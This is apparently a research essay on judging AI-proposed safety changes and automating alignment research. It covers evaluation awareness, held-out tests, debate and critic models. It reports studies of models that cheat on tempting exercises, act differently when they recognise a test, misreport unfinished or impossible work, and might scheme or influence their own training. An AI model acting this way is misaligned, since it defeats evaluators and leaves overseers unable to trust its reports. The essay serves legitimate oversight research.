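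If an AI proposes new safety training examples and the model being trained is a reward-seeker, the examples may only teach it what graders want in similar situations. Its test scores would improve even if its behaviour elsewhere did not.

### Whether recognising a test changes anything

Models increasingly recognise tests, but that matters to a reviewer only if they then act differently. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable real use. In each situation, an agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide what to do.

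All six models did worse in the evaluations than in real use, whereas most people worry about the opposite. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its scores, but telling it the evaluation's purpose made a large one. True and false purposes moved the scores in opposite directions. The gap between evaluation and real use was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. So evaluation awareness doesn't always raise a model's scores, but a model that gets better at guessing the purpose of tests could score higher without behaving any better in use.

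A small experiment suggests that this may already have happened between two versions of one Anthropic model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran an exercise that tempts models to cheat, with and without an extra line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.

| | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
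| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer version cheats 87% less than the older one with the line, but only 40% less without it, so much of the apparent improvement depends on how obvious it is that the exercise is a test. This finding comes from a couple of days' work on a single exercise, and its author calls it very tentative, but it fits with another of the results. Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5 on the author's own set of tempting exercises. On an ordinary benchmark task with exploitable flaws, however, it did cheat, and it seemed to take advantage of weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5.

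Some of that cheating was easy to overlook. On a first skim, peralice mistook the flagged runs for grader errors because the model's account of its solutions sounded honest. But the numbers in the code differed slightly from those in the account, and the difference mattered. Anyone checking whether a flag is a false alarm should compare the model's explanation with its work before believing either.

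### Held-out tests and limits on side effects

A held-out test can tell a real improvement from a change that exploits a weakness only if the test lacks that weakness. In April, the AARs' coding methods were tested on held-out problems harder than the training problems, and their maths methods on problems from a different competition. Methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on these tests, evidently because the held-out problems contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues conclude that tests of this sort can't simply detect such tricks, and recommend entirely new datasets from several fields.

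New datasets help less against a model that recognises tests, because a new benchmark still looks like a test. More realistic scenarios would help, but they are getting hard to build. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its replays of the July incident because the model recognised the simulation so often that the results would have meant little.

Chen and colleagues set limits on evaluation awareness and needless refusals as another safeguard. But the limit on refusals doesn't catch a model that agrees to help and then does the job badly.

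The limit on awareness has a larger gap, because a change can make a model act on awareness it already had. Suppose a model recognises 60% of tests both before and after a change. Before the change, it misbehaves at the same rate whether or not it recognises the test. Afterwards, it never misbehaves in a test it recognises. Tests that caught 80% of its misbehaviour now catch 32%, as in change B, because only the 40% of tests it doesn't recognise can still catch any. The change passes because awareness hasn't risen.

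Running the same scenarios with and without a cue, as in the Fable experiment, measures the change in behaviour. This works only if the model believes the cue and doesn't recognise the version without it as a test. A strict limit on awareness would also rule out many stronger models, because recognising an artificial situation depends partly on general ability. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude may say that it suspects a test but should behave the same way regardless. A limit on how much behaviour differs between the two conditions would match that aim more closely.

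### Comparing two models on questions nobody planned

Planned tests cover effects that somebody has thought of. To find others, a reviewer can run the old and new models on several thousand ordinary requests and have another model describe how the answers differ, without telling it what the change was for. Some of these differences will be due to chance, so the reviewer then checks each one on fresh requests. A second run of the old model helps here too, as it did with the support chatbot's prompt.

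There is less research on how to do this well than one would like. In the GPT-4 period, Pope worked with Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler on a research agenda for tracking how behaviour drifts when AI systems repeatedly create training data for themselves or their successors. Pope considered changes to data riskier than changes to algorithms, because data shapes a model's behaviour more directly. In one example from the agenda, a model with a slight bias against some group has to remove "factually implausible" texts from the next model's training data. It removes a few too many favourable texts about that group, which makes the next model more biased, and more of these texts are removed in the next round of filtering.

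Pope also describes a drift that affects oversight. Reinforcement learning on maths problems can make a model's final answers more accurate while its written steps contain more mistakes. A benchmark that marks only the answers would show an improvement. Someone comparing the old and new solutions could notice that the steps no longer explain the answers, and that a monitor would learn less from them.

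Ordinary requests are a poor way to find rare behaviour. If it occurs in a share *r* of requests, the chance of seeing it nowhere in *N* requests is

(1 − *r*)^*N*.

If a behaviour occurs once in 1,000 requests, a sample of 1,000 would miss it 37% of the time and a sample of 3,000 about 5% of the time. A sample that does catch it may contain only one example, which nobody recognises as important. Behaviour that needs an unusual trigger may never appear.

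The comparison also shows only differences. Under change B, the model misbehaves just as often as before, so its answers to ordinary requests would look much the same. The reviewer would need some requests that look like tests and some that look like normal use. Change A lowers misbehaviour on both, whereas a change that works through the model recognising tests lowers it only on the first. Misbehaviour is harder to score in normal use, because there is no planted temptation to show the reviewer where to look.

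### Looking inside the model

If a model recognises a test without writing that down, signs of it may still appear in the model's internal activity. Anthropic looks for these signs when it audits new models. An investigator with tools for interpreting the activity reviews each test conversation, and a judge model then scores the conversation from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings of internal activity connect awareness of a test to a particular choice the model made.

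*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures include recognition that reading the model's text would miss. They don't show whether that recognition made the model's choices better or worse, or by how much, and cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of this effect.

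To tell the two changes apart, researchers could weaken the internal signal for "this is a test" and run the same scenarios again. In the example, if misbehaviour stayed at the low measured rate, that would be evidence for change A, and if it returned to its old level, that would be evidence for B. Weakening a signal may disturb other abilities, so the researchers would also have to weaken an unrelated signal by the same amount for comparison.

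A tool fitted to detect test awareness in the old model may work less well after training changes the model's internal activity. A lower reading could then mean either that the model recognises fewer tests or that the tool no longer detects when it recognises them. Running the tool on scenarios explicitly labelled as tests would help evaluators distinguish these cases, since a working tool should give a high reading on nearly all of them.

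## Why judgement gets harder when no test can settle the question

Even with a tool that detects when a model is aware of being tested, someone must judge how much the tool's readings reveal about the model's behaviour after release, and running the tool again doesn't answer that. Plans to have AI systems do safety research depend on people making such judgements well. Those who think people can do so usually argue that checking work is easier than producing it.

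### Whether checking is easier than producing

Leike (2022) defended this idea at length in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. The plan was for AI systems to generate most alignment research while people focused on evaluating it. Leike worked on alignment at OpenAI at the time and now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team.

Leike gives examples from many fields of things that are easier to judge than to produce. Most computer scientists believe that a large class of problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. Football fans can tell which team is ahead without being able to play well, and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build. The most relevant example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet two committees that judged the same papers agreed on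 77% of them.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because both committees reject most papers. If each accepted a random quarter of them, they would agree

(1/4)² + (3/4)² = 62.5%

of the time. With that acceptance rate and 23% disagreement, each committee would reject nearly half of the papers that the other accepted (11.5 out of 25 in every hundred submissions). Leike also reports 94% agreement on accepting the top-rated papers, so reviewers do seem to recognise outstanding work. Still, two committees can agree and both be wrong.

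Leike also gives exceptions to the rule that checking work is usually easier than producing it. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Buyers of food supplements can't check what is in them without a laboratory, and the market is full of poor products. An AI system that wanted to deceive its reviewers could plant a hidden weakness in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. If code might be dangerous to run, rewriting it could be easier than finding a flaw by reading it.

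Critics think such exceptions are the norm in alignment research. One commenter on Leike's earlier essay *A minimal viable product for alignment* objects that selecting research that looks promising to reviewers also selects research that fools them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, imagines a foundation that wants an AI to tell it honestly if its forecasts about AI are groundless. Whenever the foundation holds an essay contest to find its own mistakes, the judges give the prize to someone who says the danger is even smaller than the foundation thinks, so an AI that learned from their verdicts would write reassuring essays.

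Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, puts more weight on the delegator's ignorance. Wentworth expects most things in an ordinary house, from the refrigerator to the carpet, to have faults that make the owner's life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. Buyers don't know to look for these faults, so manufacturers have little reason to remove them. Hindsight doesn't always help either. If a product needs 100 people to do their parts correctly and fails at launch, the person who built one connector may never learn whether that part was to blame. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, Wentworth predicts that the client's ignorance will usually be the main obstacle to outsourcing intellectual work.

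Defenders of Leike's idea answer that a refrigerator with hidden faults is a counterexample only if building a better one would be easier than finding the faults. They add that a client can refuse work that is hard to check. For example, no procedure can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, but someone who needs a program that stops can reject any that doesn't obviously do so.

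The two sides are partly making different claims. Finding a flaw may well be easier than inventing a good method, but reviewers may still miss the flaw. The second point matters more when approving changes to an AI system, because accepting many harmful proposals is worse than rejecting many good ones, which an AI system can replace. Reviewers can deal with confusing proposals by sending them back, but this doesn't help them catch a proposal that seems clear and is wrong.

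Leike's comparison of hours also assumes that people do the research. If an AI agent could write a comparable paper in ten hours, the 12-hour review would take longer than the research. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that with coding agents, producing a complex candidate solution is already no longer difficult, and reliably checking it has become the harder problem. AI can do some of the checking too. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike points out that confirming a bug reported by a model is much easier than finding it. But confirming one bug doesn't show that the rest of the code is sound.

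### From faster code to a new definition of honesty

Some kinds of work are much harder to check than others. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), divides research into three kinds by how people can evaluate it. Suppose an AI system proposes to speed up a model's training code, to make the model flatter users less, and to train it on a new definition of honesty.

| Proposed change | Carlsmith's kind of research | What the reviewer can go on | Kind of task |
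|---|---|---|---|
| Faster training code | A number rises | A timer and correctness checks | Checkable |
| Less flattery | Normal science | Experiments that separate rival explanations | Fuzzy |
| New definition of honesty | Conceptual work | Argument and invented cases | Fuzzy, and possibly hard to supervise |

To evaluate the faster code, the reviewer times both versions and checks that the models they produce are equally good. These checks may miss problems, but nobody disputes what counts as success.

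Judging whether a change has reduced flattery takes more interpretation. If the model agrees with users less often after the change, it may have learned to stick to the truth or to contradict everyone. An experiment can separate these explanations by testing whether the model still agrees with users who are right. Experts can still disagree about where encouragement ends and flattery begins. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this sort of work because physics and biology have made steady progress on similarly fuzzy questions using experiments and mathematics.

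Suppose the current definition of honesty counts an answer as honest if the model believes it, and the proposed one counts an answer as honest if the user would not object to it after learning everything the model knows. The proposed definition seems better because it would cover misleading omissions, but it also counts a comforting falsehood as honest if the user would rather not have heard the truth. A reviewer could notice this fault by thinking it through, but no experiment shows how many others remain. A benchmark can't settle the matter either, because whoever wrote it had to assume a definition of honesty first.

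Carlsmith calls this conceptual research and compares it to philosophy, futurism and some political debates, where people think, argue and reach a view but never get to check the answer. Disagreements in these fields tend to persist. The category depends on what evidence is available for judging the work, not on how abstract the ideas are. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual advance, but it counts as normal science because it made predictions that people could test.

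In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at AISI divide tasks somewhat differently, into those that people judge well and those that they don't. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, hardly anyone can say exactly what makes something a picture of a bus, but people rarely misidentify one. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise if human judgement about it is systematically wrong, not merely divided.

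Suppose 101 reviewers judge a proposal independently and the majority decides. If each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If the question is misleading and each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. Adding reviewers therefore helps when each is more likely to be right than wrong, but when most of them tend towards the same mistake, it makes the mistake look like a consensus.

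Reviewers can't easily tell from their own confidence which situation they are in. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of 19th-century physicists, who widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. A panel of leading physicists in 1880 would have approved this wrong answer by a large margin. Physicists changed their minds only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905.

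### How an assessment goes wrong without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to make the next one safe. They assume that the agents are not scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Even so, they argue, the plan could lead a developer to release a dangerous model in good faith:

1. The developer needs an overall safety assessment, a combined estimate from all the evidence of how likely the new model is to be unsafe. In this plan, it is the probability that the new model is scheming.
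2. Researchers can't measure that directly, because they can't safely put the model where it could do serious harm and watch what happens. They measure proxies instead, such as honesty tests, readings of internal activity and experiments on weaker models.
3. Someone has to judge what each result implies about the new model and how the results fit together. Both tasks are hard to supervise, so systematic errors get through.
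4. The assessment looks convincing, the developer releases the model, and the model joins the workforce that assesses its successor.

People would make errors at step 3 without any AI involvement. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI-generated research would be harder to catch:

- Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't.
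- AI systems make mistakes that people wouldn't, so reviewers don't look for them. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so tell the model under test what the test is for.
- Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to make the same mistakes.
- They produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and connections between papers become harder to see.
- Future safety arguments may rely on concepts that people can't follow at all.

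Training an agent on reviewers' approval can improve its proposals and still mislead developers about how much they have improved. Suppose an agent produces 100 flawed proposals, half with obvious flaws that reviewers catch 90% of the time and half with subtle flaws that they catch 10% of the time. Reviewers catch 50 and approve 50. After more training, the agent produces only 50 flawed proposals, of which 5 have obvious flaws and 45 have subtle ones. Reviewers now catch about 9 and approve about 41. The number of flawed proposals has halved, but the number approved has fallen by less than a fifth, and the share that reviewers catch has fallen from 50% to 18%. A developer who counted only the flaws that reviewers caught would see a drop from 50 to 9 and think the agent had improved much more than it had.

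The evidence for the five reasons is uneven. The disputed RLHF experiment is only weak evidence that training on approval hides errors. Anthropic's April agents found shortcuts that nobody had predicted, and they tended towards similar ideas. The volume of research is already a problem. The claim that people will be unable to follow future arguments is still a forecast. A developer could decline to rely on any argument that its staff can't follow, but it would lose some good ones.

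Current models also misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. Evaluators could detect this because they knew the tasks were impossible. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes AI systems that oversell their work and play down problems, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. Both reports concern models from the first half of 2026, so the rates will have changed. The same exaggeration would be much harder to detect in a paper about what honesty tests imply, because no one has the right answer to compare it with.

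### Outcomes that are unsafe to verify

Physicists eventually gave up the aether because they could keep experimenting, and being wrong in the meantime delayed their work but killed no one. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at AISI, Griffin (2026) explains why alignment researchers may not have that advantage.

Griffin describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to a patient shows directly whether it works, but the patient may die. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe but may not predict what happens in a person. Researchers who make AI more capable can often get feedback that is fairly direct and fairly safe. If a company tries a bad idea for improving a coding model, benchmark scores or revenue eventually fall, and the company tries something else. But to find out directly whether a very powerful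 model is safe, the company would have to release it and wait to see whether it causes a catastrophe.

The three example changes also differ in this respect. If the faster code has a bug, the developer loses a training run. If the change meant to reduce flattery backfires, users complain and the company restores the old model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. These mistakes are unpleasant, but people can learn from them. If the definition of honesty is bad, the developer might notice strange answers within a week, or the model might learn to leave out facts that users would have wanted, without users ever knowing. Waiting for complaints would not reveal the second problem.

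Many researchers think people do get to learn from failures. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) quotes Leike as saying that developers can evolve their safeguards "incrementally with our models". According to Transformer, fewer people now expect alignment to have to succeed on the first try, although Yudkowsky and others still fear there won't be enough time to iterate. The record so far supports Leike's view, since developers have seen models flatter, cheat and attack outsiders, and have changed the models' training afterwards.

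However, those failures were all visible and limited in scale. People can learn from them about a later, more dangerous failure only if it has similar causes and shows early signs. Reward hacking probably meets that condition, since small models do it constantly and researchers can study it safely. Scheming may not, because a model that is hiding an objective has a reason to avoid small failures early on. Griffin also leaves open whether automated alignment research can keep up, since that depends on finding tasks with reasonably safe and direct feedback.

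Carlsmith adds that the same error can matter far more in alignment than elsewhere. If an AI agent tells its supervisors what they want to hear about a plan for a better model, the training run fails and they start again, but they may not get another chance if it does the same with the evidence that a model is safe.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

An overall safety assessment can be badly wrong even if each piece of evidence in it is accurate. Suppose a reviewer, before seeing any research, thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming. AI agents then write ten papers, each reporting one test, and all ten tests come out favourable. Each test had an 80% chance of coming out favourable if the model is safe and a 40% chance if it is scheming.

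Each favourable result halves the odds of scheming, because 0.4/0.8 = 1/2. The odds start at 20 to 80, or 1/4. If the papers are independent, the odds end at

1/4 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/4,096,

which is a probability of about 0.02%. Most people would call that safe enough to proceed.

Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same assumption. The example from Bowkis and colleagues is the persona selection model, a theory that an AI assistant behaves like a character that the model learned to imitate in pre-training and that later training selected. Give the shared assumption a 10% chance of being wrong, and suppose that in that case every test comes out favourable with probability 0.8 whether or not the model is scheming. The results then carry no information and leave the odds where they were. Averaging over the two possibilities gives odds of

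1/4 × [0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.1] ≈ 0.025,

which is a probability of about 2.5%. That is a hundred times higher than the first answer, from the same ten results.

| Favourable papers | Chance of scheming if papers are independent | Chance of scheming with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11% | 12% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.00002% | 2.4% |

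The right-hand column hardly falls after the tenth paper. Another ten papers of the same kind would add almost nothing, but a study that tested the assumption itself could help a lot. If it cut the chance that the assumption is wrong from 10% to 1%, the chance of scheming would fall to about 0.3%. When AI agents can write papers cheaply, it is tempting to produce more of the same kind, and an assessment that counts papers would reward doing so.

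The test results don't reveal the problem either. A safe model would get eight favourable results out of ten on average, and so would a scheming model if the assumption is wrong. After ten favourable results, the chance that the assumption is wrong is about 12%, slightly higher than before.

The final answer therefore depends mostly on the reviewer's guess that the assumption has a 10% chance of being wrong, which no test in the example supplied. With ten or more papers, the chance of scheming is roughly a quarter of that guess. If the reviewer had guessed 30%, the chance of scheming after ten papers would be about 7%. So two careful people who agree about every experiment could still disagree about whether to release the model.

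Reviewers would have to deal with many partly shared assumptions at once. Papers may share an AI author, an interpretability tool or a human reviewer, including that reviewer's blind spots. A change in the model can also undermine many papers together. For instance, if a new model learned to influence its own training, every paper that had assumed this was impossible would become unreliable.

Safety engineers have a partial remedy, the Bayesian belief network, a diagram of how conclusions depend on one another, with a probability attached to each link. Drawing one would force the reviewer in the example to write down the shared assumption, but a network can't include an assumption that nobody has noticed. The reviewer could instead base the assessment on a few key papers, which would make the connections easier to follow. But if an AI agent chooses those papers, the reviewer has to trust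 its choice, and Bowkis and colleagues regard that as replacing one difficult judgement with another.

### Whether benchmarks can replace judges

If human judgement is this unreliable, developers might prefer to rely on benchmarks, and they should do so when comparing many similar proposals. Anthropic's August study used benchmarks to rank far more training methods than a panel of experts could have read.

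Even with a benchmark, someone still has to judge what it should measure and how far a good score applies to situations it doesn't cover. *The Verification Horizon* argues that this holds even for code, where tests are unusually good, because every check people can build is only a proxy for what they intended.

A benchmark can also become the shared assumption in the calculation above. If an honesty benchmark rewards sounding careful, every method that agents develop against it will tend to have the same fault, so ten papers reporting improved scores will not be ten independent pieces of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues expect this to get worse when agents invent the measures themselves, since a flaw in one measure would spread to all the research that optimises for it.

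In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei looks forward to a world where AI solves anything people can measure, and expects AI to be much better at tasks whose results are easy to verify than at other tasks. If Wei is right, measured safety could improve much faster than safety in situations no benchmark covers.

Scheming is especially hard to benchmark because developers have no collection of advanced models known to be scheming. Researchers can build a partial substitute by training a model to pursue a hidden objective and checking whether auditors find it. Because the researchers know the objective, they can tell when an auditing method fails. They must still judge whether a method that succeeds on a deliberately altered model would also work on one that developed its own objective in training.

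### How far experiments can take the reviewer

Carlsmith has other reasons for optimism besides benchmarks. Experiments on AI models have some advantages over experiments in biology or physics, because researchers can look inside the model, rerun it as often as they like and get results quickly. Many alignment experiments also need less computing power than experiments on making models more capable. Companies also have commercial reasons to get better at evaluating AI's work, because they want it to do research in other sciences.

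Carlsmith therefore proposes first automating experimental research, which people can evaluate fairly well, and then using it to improve the methods for judging conceptual research, such as debates between AI systems or studies of how models generalise from easy tasks to hard ones. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build AI researchers as good as the best human experts without major conceptual advances, but expects them to need more such advances on the way to systems far beyond that level.

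Anthropic's August study supports the first part of this. The AISI experiments on attacks against outsiders are less encouraging, because they left open the empirical question of whether Anthropic's newer models had improved or had recognised the test.

Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that experimental work is as easy to check as it looks. An agent that searches for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviour to look for, how to build the scenario, how to read an ambiguous conversation and which results to report. A reviewer can confirm that the code ran correctly without checking any of these choices. No single choice is very important, but together they affect whether the experiment is valid and which mistakes it shares with other experiments.

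Carlsmith agrees with the other side that a case for a model's safety is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. They still disagree about how much of this work there is and whether people can do it well enough by themselves. Better models may not be enough to resolve this disagreement, because *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper, argues that institutional capacity, not the AI's intelligence, is the main limit on automated alignment research.

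A reviewer can still work out which questions about a conceptual proposal an experiment could answer. Before training anything on the new definition of honesty or the old one, the reviewer could have a model apply both to several hundred varied cases, and then read the cases where the verdicts differ. People who dislike the new definition should write some of the cases, since they are more likely to think of ones like the user who would rather not hear the truth. This would show with fairly little effort what the change means in practice, though the reviewer would still have to decide which verdicts are right.

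## AI help for the human reviewer

Comparing two definitions of honesty over several hundred cases is slow, and the reviewer may still choose wrongly. Scalable oversight means using AI to help people judge work they could not judge unaided. A model can criticise the work, two models can debate it, or people and models can split the judgement into smaller parts.

Suppose an AI system proposes 5,000 example conversations for training a model to be less deceptive. In each one, a user presses the model to state something false, and the model tells the truth instead. But 60 of the replies meant to be truthful contain factual errors, and no conversation covers misleading someone by leaving a fact out. A model trained on this set might stop lying outright but still mislead people by omission. A reviewer who read 200 conversations at random would probably come across two or three of the errors and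 might never think of the missing category.

### A critic that lists faults

A critic is a model that reads a piece of work and comments on its faults. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained one at OpenAI to review computer code:

1. Programmers edit a subtle bug into code that a model wrote, and describe the bug.
2. The critic writes several critiques of the altered code.
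3. The programmers rank the critiques, knowing which bug a good one should mention.
4. A reward model learns to predict the rankings, and the critic trains to score well with it.

Planting a bug lets raters penalise a critique for missing a fault they might not have noticed themselves. The AI critic found far more of the planted bugs than paid programmers did, although the programmers typically had five years' experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the critic's reviews to the programmers' 63% of the time. Programmers working with the critic wrote more complete reviews than programmers working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than the critic alone.

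That critic is long out of date, but one of its problems probably remains. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but also contained more false claims, so someone had to sort the true claims from the false.

A critic could read all 5,000 conversations in the deception training set and quote each doubtful reply with a comment. Looking up the facts takes a few minutes per comment, so the reviewer could probably find most of the 60 errors. The gap in the set is harder to find this way, because OpenAI's critic attached its comments to quoted passages, and a missing kind of conversation has no passage to quote. The reviewer could separately ask the critic which kinds of deception the set leaves out, but would then have to decide which omissions matter and whether the list is complete.

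Reviewers of research papers have had a similar experience. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey from AAAI-26, an AI conference that added AI reviews to the human ones. Of the committee members who responded, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed it had overlooked points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper.

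### Two models arguing before a judge

In a debate, two copies of a model take opposite sides of a question, such as whether the training set will make the new model less deceptive overall. They exchange written arguments and replies for a fixed number of rounds, and then a person picks the winner. If developers also use debate for training, the winning side gets the reward. Proponents hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie, so that honest arguments tend to win.

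In the example, the opposing model might point out that no conversation covers omissions. The supporting model might respond with an experiment in which a small model, trained only on refusing to lie, also left out fewer important facts. The reviewer no longer has to read 5,000 conversations and can check that the experiment took place, but still has to judge whether the result would hold for a much larger model.

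Two experiments compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer, which was correct half the time. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half of the judges held mainstream views on the subject and half were sceptics. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used statements about little-known technologies and chose judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic.

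| Share of correct judgements | Debate, before → after | Single adviser, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Debate did better partly because it led judges to abandon right answers less often. When a wrong adviser contradicted a judge who had started out right, the judge kept the right answer only 49% of the time. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of sessions with an adviser, compared with 9% of debates.

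People who judged debates in the technology experiment were right only 57.6% of the time. The percentages suggest that there were about 90 of them, which would put their accuracy only about one and a half standard errors above chance. They were also overconfident, since across the debates in that experiment, those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time. Debate also helped groups that decided by confidence-weighted vote, which were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

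*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) argues that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it. Training a debater on people's verdicts also gives it an incentive to learn which rhetoric persuades them. So far, the evidence on such training comes from studies with AI judges. Carro and colleagues credit *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) with the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback, though in another study the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

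A weaker AI model may not be a good replacement for the human judge. When Carro and colleagues tested several models as judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

### Splitting the judgement into parts

Recursive reward modelling applies the idea of assisted judgement repeatedly:

1. People train a helper on a small task they can judge themselves, such as checking whether a source supports a reply.
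2. With several such helpers, people judge a larger piece of work.
3. Their assisted judgements train a reward model, which trains a more capable system.
4. That system provides the helpers for the next, harder task.

McAleese and colleagues described their critic as only the first step of this process and did not know whether later steps would work. A reviewer and the helpers might split the decision about the deception training set as follows.

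| Part of the judgement | What the reviewer can go on |
|---|---|
| Are the replies true? | Sources that a helper finds |
| Do the conversations vary enough? | Counts of topics, tones and kinds of pressure |
| Does a small model lie less after training on them? | A held-out test |
| Does that test cover deception or only lying? | Judgement about what deception includes |
| Will the result hold for the full-sized model? | Judgement, with some evidence from earlier models |

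Splitting a task between an AI and humans is only as good as the list of parts the task is broken into. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini divide each of 191 difficult questions into about nine parts. The model answered the parts it was confident about, passed the rest (about a fifth of the parts) to people recruited online, and then combined all the answers into one. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 on looking up facts. It fell by 42 points on graduate-level science questions and did not change on three tests of detecting deception.

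The model had divided up the conversations' subject matter instead of the question of whether the AI in them was behaving deceptively, so a conversation about gardening produced parts about gardening. There were few questions of each type, so the sizes of the gains are uncertain. But a helper in the example could fail in the same way, by turning 5,000 conversations into thousands of factual questions without asking about omissions.

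Splitting a review into parts works better when people already have a list of the parts, which nobody has for deception. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied court cases that a plaintiff can win because the defendant never responded, where a reviewer checks the file against a list of requirements. People working alone did worse than the AI assistant on every requirement, but people using the assistant did better than the assistant alone on most of them. They accepted some of its wrong recommendations but caught most.

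### Judging the parts and recombining them

One of Bowkis and colleagues' two objections to relying on these methods for AI safety research is that the smallest parts of a question may still need judgement. Debate and recursive reward modelling assume that a person can give a clear, correct answer once the question is small enough. But experts can disagree about a question as short as "does this test cover deception or only lying?", and splitting it further doesn't make them agree. Splitting is still worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but it is an open question how often that is true in alignment research.

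They also object that even good answers to the parts may not determine the answer to the whole. In a debate about a logical proof, finding one false step defeats the conclusion. Assessing a training set doesn't work this way, because each part comes with a probability and the probabilities are related.

Suppose the reviewer thinks each of the five parts in the table has a 90% chance of coming out well, and the change is safe only if all five do. If the parts are independent, the chance is

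0.9⁵ ≈ 59%.

If the five parts all succeed or fail together, the chance that the whole change works is 90%. If no two ever fail together, the five 10% risks add up and leave 50%. The reviewer could therefore judge the risk of every part correctly and still not know which of these chances is closer to the truth. A shared cause of failure improves the odds here, but it made them much worse for the ten papers that relied on one assumption, so no simple rule for adjusting the total is safe.

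Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing methods cannot yet produce a reliable overall safety assessment. Those methods could still help with a smaller decision, such as whether to send this training set back for correction, since one serious fault would justify sending it back.

### Advice that makes reviewers worse

Experiments in which the adviser is wrong half the time make simple trust look worse than it would be with a better adviser. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told people, accurately, that the AI was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". In their first study, 192 people each answered four difficult questions on law, medicine or an invented language, three of which the model got right. After talking with the model, people were right 71% of the time, compared with the 75% they would have scored by copying its answers.

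Showing people the model's arguments for both possible answers before the conversation helped when the model was wrong, but did not help significantly overall. In a second study, 106 people had about 20 minutes to research each of 48 questions online. Half also got a list of points to check, which the model had written to help them test its answer. They scored 73%, and those without the list scored 74%. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after the research, even when those answers were wrong, so a developer who counted hours of research as evidence of careful review would have been misled.

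What the AI helper shows the reviewer makes a difference. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested nine forms of help with checking facts in AI-written sentences, focusing on 280 sentences the AI checker was unsure about.

People who saw only the search results and quotations an AI checker had found were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for people without help. This evidence raised accuracy when the checker's verdict was right and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but made people significantly less accurate than those without help when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

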